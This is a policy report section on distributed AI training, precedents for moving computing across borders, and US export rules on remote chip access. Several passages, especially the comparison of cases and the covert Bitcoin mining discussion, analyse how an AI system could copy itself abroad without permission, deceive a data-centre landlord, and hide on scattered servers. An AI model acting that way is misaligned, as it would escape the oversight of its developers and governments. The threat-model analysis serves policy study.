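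These savings make training less efficient, because the groups' copies of the model diverge when they train separately. Epoch AI estimates that splitting training among eight groups instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. By a simple extrapolation, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single cluster. Each group also works best as a small cluster, and *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) recommends training each copy on chips in one place with fast links.

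In the original DiLoCo, a group of chips that stopped would hold up the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* with a central program, the "syncer", that merges whatever updates have arrived and lets late groups catch up. They simulated frequent failures among 1.2 million chips. With eight groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could also drop failed chips. They designed the system for hardware failures, but it would also help if a government closed one site, because the run would continue on the others.

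### The largest runs over the internet

Several small companies have used such methods to train models on computers with different owners. The largest completed run appears to be Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained with SparseLoCo. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run.

| Run | Weights | Training text (tokens) | Hardware | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 82% of time spent computing |
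| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 groups of 8 or more B200s | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | 63% of an H100 cluster's efficiency |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centres | About 65% of a data centre's speed |

Covenant's groups computed for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged results in only 70 seconds over connections no faster than a good home line. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly more than the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it is a bit old-fashioned for 2026. An earlier run, Nous Research's 40-billion-weight Consilience, scored 24.2%, no better than guessing. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*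 describes that run as proof that the method worked at scale and announces a move to training more useful models.

Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B divide the model itself among the participants, so each participant needs only one GPU. Neighbouring parts of the model must then exchange intermediate results constantly, and both projects compress these heavily. Orion's compression reduces each message from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2 (Cruz, *Orion-100B*). Orion's developers stopped training after two days to save money, so it is only a demonstration. At 9,000 tokens a second, Orion would take almost four years to train on as much text as Covenant did.

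All of these runs are tiny by the standards of the leading companies. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant. That is within the range Epoch AI gave in December 2025 for the largest internet runs, which it put about 1,000 times below the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Even an academic project with a conventional cluster can do nearly six times as much computing as Covenant. Marin, which began at Stanford, started training a 535-billion-weight model in August 2026 on chips that Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes as a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 Nvidia rack systems, which contain 792 chips, and needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations over three months.

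BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans to train a trillion-weight successor to Covenant on the same network. The company behind Covenant had already left the network, and the new run may be difficult to organise.

Training runs over the internet also have central points that a government could act against. Covenant's participants exchanged their results through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. A single program controlled which computers could join the Pluralis-8B run. The organisers could probably replace either, but an order to the right company would at least interrupt the run.

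### Training across linked campuses

Large companies have better networks and a different motive, which is mainly to find enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that five gigawatts is hard to get in one place, and easier to get if a run is spread over several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

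Tests suggest that training can be spread over long distances. Nvidia trained its Nemotron-4 340B model on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and reached over 96% of the speed of a single site. Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-weight model with eight groups of chips in four parts of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that this run needed links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second and was more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over such distances. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth for it.

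London and Berlin are roughly a thousand kilometres apart, so sites in different countries could work together in the same way. Engineers have already built a small system of this sort. CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026) describes servers in Frankfurt controlling Nvidia chips in Quebec and AMD chips in Atlanta.

The main obstacle to companies moving training abroad or spreading it over several countries is that most large sites are in the United States. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies' runs across their own sites from community training over the internet, which has no central point of control. Company runs are much closer to the frontier, but a government can order their operator to stop.

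### Reinforcement learning spreads more easily

After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so the computers that do it don't need fast links to one another. They download the latest weights and send back text.

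The downloads don't have to hold up the work either, because the computers can keep using weights that are two to five updates old. INTELLECT-2, the largest run of this kind by the end of 2025, used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing 32-billion-weight model. At two bytes per weight, the weights take up 64 gigabytes and can be sent over a 1-gigabit-per-second link in less than nine minutes. The computers that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the weights, so about 80% of the work could be spread around the world.

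The remaining 20% still needed well-connected chips. The developer, Prime Intellect, also chose to do its larger INTELLECT-3 run centrally, which suggests that a cluster is more convenient when one is available.

### Could better algorithms close the gap?

Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that "no core technical blocker" prevents training over the internet. The company has a commercial interest in this technology, but Epoch AI is also optimistic that bandwidth won't be the limit soon, partly because slow links can be less of a problem for larger models. If engineers split a model by layers and double the width of each layer, computation roughly quadruples while the data sent between layers only doubles.

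Merging also seems to work better in longer runs. Google DeepMind trained a 2-billion-weight model with both methods. Decoupled DiLoCo's average score on text tests was slightly lower after 26 billion tokens (54.4 vs. 55.1) and slightly higher after 1.3 trillion (64.9 vs. 64.5). Newer variants such as *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* let groups merge their weights only approximately, so they spend less time waiting for slow connections.

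However good the algorithms, training a large model over the internet would still require many chips. Epoch AI found that the computation used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because the organisers would need far more hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to GPT-4. Bitcoin's network, with equipment worth about $30 billion, is a more hopeful comparison, but its miners earn money directly from their machines. Owners of good AI chips can already rent them to AI companies, so a volunteer network would have to offer these owners something better.

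### What could a group without a large cluster train?

AI instances, or the people running them, could keep running an open-weight model even if they had access only to scattered chips. BigScience's *Petals* lets volunteers split a model across their consumer GPUs. It generates at most six tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model, so a 1,000-token answer takes almost three minutes.

They could also fine-tune the model. Covenant's developers turned their model into a chatbot with 14.8 billion tokens of examples, just over 1% of the text in the main run. At the main run's speed, a single group of eight B200s could have done this in about three weeks. Reinforcement learning could also improve a model's skills at particular tasks. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a 2-billion-weight model on 16 separate GPUs over the internet, and building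 a 9-billion-weight model from an existing one.

Covenant's main training run took about 80 days, judging by its batch sizes and timing. The same network would need more than 200 years for a run 1,000 times as large, which is about the scale of Grok 4, a frontier model.

One medium-sized cluster would be far more useful than many volunteers' computers. If 16,000 H100s, as many as Yotta has in India, worked together at 30% of their rated speed, they could match Covenant's run in just over a day and GPT-4's in about seven weeks. A run on the scale of Grok 4's would take them about three years. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, the leading developers would by then be using more than 100 times that much computation.

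## When have computing workloads moved across borders under pressure?

Companies and governments have moved computing abroad at short notice several times in recent years. Chinese AI developers did it to use chips they couldn't buy at home, Bitcoin miners to escape a ban, Ukraine to protect its records from an invasion, and Gulf businesses because drones hit their data centres. Each case helps show what computing can move, how fast, and who can still stop it afterwards.

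### Chinese developers and rented chips

In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that the drives contained 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. The company had rented about 300 servers at a Malaysian data centre, probably containing around 2,400 advanced Nvidia chips. The engineers later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

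They carried the data because they thought sending it over the internet could take months, which suggests a poor connection out of China. Sending 80 terabytes would take 74 days at 100 megabits per second, but only 18 hours at 10 gigabits per second. The finished model was easier to bring home because its weights were at most about a hundredth of the size of the data.

Before the flight, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks improving the data and adjusting the training program, since major changes would be hard to make once the data had left. The company first rented from the data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who was using their chips, the data centre asked for a Malaysian customer, so the Chinese firm registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Malaysia's government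 said it was checking the press accounts (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025).

Larger contracts followed. The table gives the reported terms.

| Customer | Location | Chips | Reported value | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,304 Nvidia Blackwell | About $100 million | Customer found before the purchase |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 Nvidia B200 | Over $2.5 billion | Planned, March 2026 |
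| ByteDance | Indonesia | Over 7,000 Nvidia B200 | Not given | Under consideration, March 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Indonesia | Nvidia Blackwell, number not given | $150 million | Scrapped, November 2026 |

INF Tech rents its servers from the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. According to Tom's Hardware, Indosat bought the 32 racks only after the server maker, Aivres, had found it a customer. The chips ByteDance would use in Malaysia would match the computing power of about 90,000 H100s, slightly more than Huawei's whole campus at Horinger. Aolani Cloud would own them, though Reuters reported that it had only about $100 million of hardware at the time. Nvidia said that the export rules allowed such arrangements "by design", and Aolani said that its customers had no claim over the chips, according to The Decoder. The lack of a claim made the rental lawful, but it also meant that ByteDance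 would have no chips to take away if the contract ended.

In November 2026 Chinese companies began to expect the US government to close this route. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that some were asking foreign data centres to reserve capacity, and that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same. A week later, a US rule took effect requiring licences for much of this business. Moonshot had already dropped its Indonesian deal in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

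Moonshot usually releases major models six months apart. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the company who said the gap could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its computing abroad. Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters by the end of 2026, but one unnamed source said the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Chips are only part of the explanation. Z.AI was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

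Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Data centre operators in the region, where Chinese firms had dominated the rental market, started looking for American customers. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. At that price, Moonshot's $150 million would have rented about 2,400 chips for a year.

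### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles and earn new bitcoins when they succeed. Miners can join pools, which combine their machines and divide the rewards. In May 2021 China's central government announced a crackdown on mining, and over the next few weeks one province after another closed its mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at Cambridge University, tracked where mining took place. It estimates each country's share of mining from the internet addresses of miners who connect to pools, though only some pools provide data.

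China's share fell from 44% in May 2021 to zero in July and August. The other countries' shares rose sharply, but much of the increase came from China's shutdown reducing the world total. The third column below shows what each share would have been if all of China's machines had stopped in April and none had moved.

| Country | April 2021 | If China's machines had just stopped | August 2021 | January 2022 |
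|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 31% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 15% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 13% | 11% | 5% |
| Canada | 3% | 6% | 10% | 6% |

So by August the United States had gained only about four percentage points more than the shutdown alone would have given it. Its larger gain came later, when it reached 38% even though China had a share again.

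The first machines left quickly, but the move as a whole took months. Sichuan province cut off its miners on about 20 June, and a day later BIT Mining, a Chinese company with machines there, announced that its first 320 machines had reached Kazakhstan. It planned to send another 2,600 by 1 July. CNBC reported that a logistics company in Guangzhou was flying three tonnes of machines to Maryland. Cambridge found that the Bitcoin network's total computing power fell by 38% in June and recovered by 20% over July and August. It returned to its old peak around the end of the year, partly because miners had added new machines. Miners with equipment in crates had to wait for sites with enough power, much as AI developers do.

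Many miners never left China. In September 2021 the country's recorded share jumped from zero to 22%. Nobody could have installed so many machines in a month, so Cambridge concluded that miners had kept working secretly through the summer and hidden their locations with foreign proxy servers, which pass on traffic under their own addresses. Some of the mining that the August figures place in other countries was therefore probably in China. But the total fell by 38%, so a great many machines did stop, at least for a while.

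Bitcoin mining used roughly 15 gigawatts at the time, so the covert fifth would have used about 3 gigawatts, three times the IT power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Miners could hide it by splitting the load among many small sites, using power from small hydroelectric dams, and in some places probably relying on local officials to ignore it.

Kazakhstan was nearby and had cheap coal power, but its grid could not supply enough electricity. Demand grew about 8% in 2021, several times the usual rate, and the government blamed unregistered miners for shortages. On 5 January 2022 the government shut down the internet during mass protests, and Bitcoin's worldwide computing power fell by more than a tenth within hours, which is consistent with Cambridge's estimate of Kazakhstan's share. Later that month the national grid company cut off power to registered miners as well. By mid-March the authorities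 had closed 106 unregistered mining farms and seized about 67,000 pieces of equipment. Within nine months, miners who had moved to Kazakhstan to escape another government had lost their power, and some had also lost their machines.

### Ukraine's records leave the country

Before 2022, Ukrainian rules kept most government data on servers inside Ukraine. Parliament passed a law on cloud services on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, and emergency rules in March let public bodies and banks store data abroad.

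*Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* (2022) is AWS's account of how it helped move Ukrainian data out of the country. On the day of the invasion, AWS staff met Ukraine's ambassador in London and listed the most important records by hand, including the registers of people, property and taxes. AWS then flew suitcase-sized storage devices from Dublin to Poland, and they went on to Ukraine from there. Ukrainian officials copied data onto the devices and sent them back. Other data was sent over the internet. By the end of 2022, AWS held more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) from ministries, universities and companies.

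PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of customer data in less than 45 days. Sending the data over the internet alone would have required an average speed of about 8 gigabits per second.

Microsoft, which also took in Ukrainian government data, reported in *Defending Ukraine* (2022) that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a government data centre. By then, the government had moved much of its work to data centres across Europe.

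Russia could not physically strike those data centres without attacking a NATO country, though it could still try to hack them. In exchange for this protection, Ukraine came to depend on Amazon, Microsoft and the host governments. All of them wanted the move to succeed, so the case is weak evidence on whether a state could evacuate its data against the wishes of the countries that control the cloud.

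### The Gulf in 2026

In early March 2026, in the first days of the war in Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known military disruption of a data centre run by a major American technology company, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

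AWS designs each region so that if one availability zone fails, customers can continue in the others. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian 2026) explains that the strikes defeated this design by disabling two of the three Emirati zones at once. Several large banks and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app, had outages. AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and send their traffic to other parts of the world.

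Customers with copies elsewhere recovered quickly. Careem and several payment and trading apps resumed service from AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. The website of the business news publisher EnterpriseAM, which was hosted in the Emirates, was down for more than a day before a backup in another jurisdiction took over. Staff restored the missing data by hand from their local systems.

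Emirati rules also required banks to keep sensitive data in the country, so they could not lawfully switch to a working region abroad. About a week after the strikes, the central bank gave them temporary permission to run some functions from foreign data centres, according to Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*. The UAE Cybersecurity Council also temporarily let organisations store certain data offshore, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's guide *Middle East Operational Resilience*.

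Companies redirecting their traffic preferred India and Singapore. CIO Insider's *AWS and Microsoft Azure to Transfer Workloads to India and Singapore* (2026) described cloud providers urgently seeking capacity in Mumbai, Chennai, Hyderabad and Kochi, mainly for banks. The Indian data centre company Yotta told Business Today (2026) that India could absorb 15 to 20% of the Gulf's workloads within three to six months. Yotta would profit from that business, so its estimate is probably high, and even then at least 80% of the workloads would have to stay in the Gulf or go to other countries.

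Most of this work was probably banking, shopping and websites, which run on ordinary servers. In the Oxford census of 2023, neither Bahrain nor the Emirates had AI chips in a major provider's public cloud region. The evacuation therefore didn't test whether other countries had enough spare AI chips to take on a large AI workload.

Drones disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again in late March. In September, AWS said that it could not restore data stored only in one of the Emirati zones, and the Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

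Cloud companies still operate in the Gulf. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that analysts expected businesses to spread their data across more locations, and expected Europe to gain and the Emirates to remain active.

### Speed, hosts and hiding places

| Case | What crossed the border | Time taken | Who could stop it at the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
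| Chinese developers | Training data out, weights back | A flight, after more than 8 weeks of preparation | Landlords, host governments, the United States |
| Bitcoin miners | Machines | Days for the first, about six months overall | Host governments and grid companies |
| Ukraine | Records and applications | Under 45 days for the largest bank | Cloud companies and host governments |
| Gulf businesses | Records, applications and users' requests | About a day with a backup | Cloud companies and host governments |

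Data and software moved within days or weeks when suitable computers were already running at the destination. Only the miners had to move their computers, which took months. Much like a Gulf business, an AI system could switch to a second country within a day if its files and a usable model were already there, but otherwise it might lose everything. Even a very large model's weights would be much smaller than the 4 petabytes of data that PrivatBank moved.

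The owners of all these workloads had help that an AI system moving itself might not get. The Chinese developer had money, company directors and employees who could walk through customs. An AI agent would need people to act for it, or would have to deceive a landlord about who the customer was. Regulators in Ukraine and the Emirates changed their rules to let data leave the country, and Amazon urged its customers in the Gulf to leave. If an AI system copied itself without permission, the same companies and governments would be trying to shut it down. But it wouldn't wait for a central bank's approval, and it could copy itself before anyone knew to look for the copies.

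None of the moves put a workload beyond the reach of every government. Moonshot lost its Indonesian deal within days of an announcement in Washington, and Kazakhstan could shut down its miners by cutting their grid power. The workloads that best withstood a hostile government were those whose operators kept them hidden in China.

Covert mining is therefore the most worrying precedent for AI. An AI system's electricity use could be small enough to hide in the same way, since a server that can hold a trillion-weight model draws about as much power as three mining machines. But miners had two advantages. China already had many mining machines when the ban came, whereas good AI chips are scarce and valuable enough that sellers and governments try to keep track of them. Miners can also earn money from the Bitcoin network without identifying themselves, while a hidden AI system would need customers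 or a sponsor to pay for its electricity, and any of them could reveal it.

Hidden AI would be harder to measure than hidden Bitcoin mining. Anyone can estimate Bitcoin's total computing power from its public ledger, which is how outsiders saw the Chinese shutdown in June 2021 and the Kazakh one within hours. No similar public count exists for running AI instances, so if a government closed a large AI site and its work reappeared on thousands of scattered servers, outsiders might not notice.

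## Which states can reach a workload that runs abroad, and by what means?

The host country can stop a workload most directly, because the servers are on its territory. Any other government has to get the host to act, give orders to a company it has authority over, or threaten the operator's supply of chips. The United States can use all three methods in much of the world. China can use the first two in fewer places, and most other governments have little power over computing outside their borders.

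### What a host government can do

A host government will usually start with an order to the data centre's operator, since other options are less targeted. The operator knows which servers a customer rents, so it can shut those down and preserve the files on them without disturbing anyone else.

| Measure | Effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Order to the operator | Stops one customer's servers | The operator has to cooperate and know who the customer is |
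| Search | Investigators can copy files and logs | The customer may have encrypted them |
| Seizure | Removes the machines | Other customers may lose their servers too |
| Cutting grid power | Stops the whole building | Generators or gas turbines can run until the fuel is gone |
| Cutting the network | Outside users can't reach the model | Training, or agents inside the building, can continue |

In early 2022, Kazakhstan's Bitcoin miners lost their internet access, then their grid power and in some cases their machines, within about ten weeks. But such measures affect only machines inside the country. If a customer has copies of an agent's files abroad and another place to run the model, a raid in Malaysia, for example, would only interrupt the work.

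A foreign government has to ask the host state for help, because it can't lawfully send its own police into the data center. The host can refuse or take months. Richardson and colleagues note that a state may also claim authority over conduct that has substantial effects on its territory. A government could use this principle to prosecute people who ran an AI system abroad to defraud its citizens, but it would still need the host or the operator to switch the system off.

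### Orders to companies abroad

The United States and China can demand data or help from their companies abroad under laws such as the American CLOUD Act of 2018 and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, but these laws mainly concern information. To stop a workload abroad, the United States is more likely to use export controls or sanctions, as it did in June 2026 with the letter that led Anthropic to shut down its newest models.

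By Richardson and colleagues' count, American companies operate 18% of the data centre projects outside the United States, and these account for 48% of the investment there, or roughly $170 billion. Chinese companies operate 8% of the projects, which account for 5% of the investment. Their projects outside China are mostly in Africa and South Asia. The Chinese figures are probably too low because the survey has limited coverage of China.

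An order from the home government can conflict with the law of the host country. EU law, for example, restricts handing personal data to a foreign authority without an international agreement. A company with most of its executives and assets in the United States would probably obey the US government, but the host country could respond by taking over the data centre.

In 2024 Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that governments regulate AI developers through the companies that rent computing to them. As Richardson and colleagues describe the proposal, these companies could keep records, verify AI companies' commitments about their use of computing, and enforce regulations. A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips, how many they use and for how long. If a government required developers to report every training run above a certain size, the provider could tell the regulator which customers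 had enough chips for such a run. The regulator could compare this with what those customers had reported, and order the provider to close the account of any customer that had broken the rules.

The main advantage of working through cloud providers, compared with export controls, is that they can act on chips already installed. But a provider can't easily see what a customer is computing, and a developer could split its work among several providers so that none of them noticed how much computing it was using in total. The proposal also requires the provider to be separate from the developer. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so a regulator would have to rely on them to report on themselves.

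### How renting escaped the export rules

The United States claims authority over advanced AI chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, because the factory uses American technology. For years it restricted who could buy the chips but did little to restrict who could use them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this was because BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, concluded in January 2009 that selling computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't lawfully buy an H100 chip could therefore rent one abroad.

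Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary outside China. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce a broader rule that had absorbed this requirement, which made it unclear whether the requirement still applied. A year later, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

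The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing the chips they had, until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that the guidance didn't define the term. They add that Congress's audit office had already found that the 2025 announcement was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The office couldn't force BIS to enforce anything, but its finding gave exporters another reason to doubt which rules applied.

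### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends the licence requirement to chips that Chinese companies rent. It applies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), this group has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

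A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide such companies with a "significant volume" of computing. This applies whatever country the data centre is in, and whether the companies get access directly or through an intermediary. If a data centre first serves other customers and later rents its chips to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. BIS will decide on applications case by case, so it may approve some.

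"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers that together draw just under a megawatt.

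The recent Chinese rentals were much larger. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Indonesia came to about seven times the threshold, and the 36,000 chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia came to more than 100 times. Running at 30% of their rated speed, 760 H100s could in about 24 days match the training run of Covenant-72B, the largest completed over the internet, but they would need nearly three years for a run on GPT-4's scale.

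The threshold restricts inference much less. H200s have the same total processing performance (TPP) as H100s but more memory. Ninety-five H200 servers could each hold a copy of a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight, with room in total for about 6,700 agents with long records. A Chinese company could run them all without the company renting it the servers needing a licence under this part of the rule.

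A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its rentals among several data centres. The rule counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Independent copies of a model don't need such links, so a company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators might avoid the rule, although the operators would have to be sure that the sites didn't count as linked. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

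**The five added countries** are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips there, whoever will use them, because the US government considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from this licence requirement, provided that exporters file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in Malaysia. If they use it to expand, the United States will have authority over more of the operators there, as well as over the chip supply.

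The table applies the rules to some invented cases.

| Case | Export licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| Microsoft imports H100s into Malaysia for Malaysian customers | No, if the exporter files reports |
| Microsoft then rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company | Yes, because of the customer |
| A Norwegian company rents 500 H100s in Norway to a Chinese company | No, because this is below the threshold |
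| The Chinese company's Norwegian subsidiary buys 500 H100s | Yes, because of the buyer |
| A Chinese company uses 10,000 H100s in Texas from Beijing | No, because the chips never leave the United States |

The Texas case illustrates a large gap in the law. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research company SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The US government could at least inspect such a site or shut it down, because it would be on American territory.

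The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media use to choose what each user sees. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can often run both a recommender and a language model, so someone has to check what the customer runs on them.

**Customer checks** are the responsibility of data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories, which must look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in the listed countries. In the case of the Chinese AI company that rented chips through a newly registered firm in Kuala Lumpur, a data centre that checked only the firm's registration would find a Malaysian customer. To detect the Chinese link, it would have to find out who owned the firm's offshore parent.

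The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chips made abroad. Factories already had to presume that certain advanced chips were meant for data centres and needed a licence. Designers in places subject to a licence requirement now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Huawei reportedly got many of its Ascend 910C processor dies from Taiwan through a shell company, so checks on ownership may matter as much as the licence requirement.

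| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for shipments already on their way to arrive |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold must have a licence |

After the February deadline, an operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions". The US government can also put companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods. Countries that tolerate evasion may face limits on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements and a worse status in the export-control system. These penalties give the US government some power over chips that are already abroad. For example, an operator in Johor can keep running its H100s for a Chinese customer, but it may then be unable to buy replacements.

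### The January 2025 rule and the control on weights

The November rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and treated companies differently by home country. A JD Supra summary describes "universal" authorisations for data centre companies from a list of favoured places and "national" ones for companies from most other countries. Companies from China and other embargoed countries could get neither. Under one exemption, exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

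The AI Diffusion Rule would also have controlled the export of some model weights. It covered only closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. A developer might have needed a licence to put a copy of such a model in a foreign cloud region. BIS never enforced this control.

Although the AI Diffusion Rule has been removed, the US government can still restrict particular models, as it did with Anthropic's in June. But it has to decide on each restriction separately, and a developer can otherwise send its weights abroad without asking permission. Even the rule could not have kept open-weight models in the country.

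### Checking who the customer is and where the chip is

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. The November 2026 rule also requires customer checks, but as part of complying with chip licences. It covers data centre operators of any nationality but focuses on customers from China and the other listed countries. A provider that rents only to Brazilian companies would have no reason under the remote access control to report what those companies train. Nanos and colleagues list the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote use, among the bills that may follow.

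Customer checks don't reveal whether the chips are still in the building. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, called for exported AI chips to include a way of verifying their location. One method uses the time that a signal takes to travel:

1. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
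3. The computer checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

A signal takes five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres of fibre, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing could not answer a computer in Singapore in less than 45 milliseconds. The chip's owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem nearer.

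The check has weaknesses. Someone who extracted the secret key could answer from another machine, and a slow network could make an honest owner look suspicious. If a chip stops responding, the seller knows that something may be wrong but not where the chip went. The check would also not have flagged ByteDance's planned rentals in Malaysia, because the chips would have been at the location listed in the paperwork.

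### How many chips get past the controls?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods because a smuggler has to divert each chip from the legal supply chain and then usually sells it in China.

The first method starts from indictments and press investigations. These allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100s.

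| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| All others | About 17,000 | About 20,000 |

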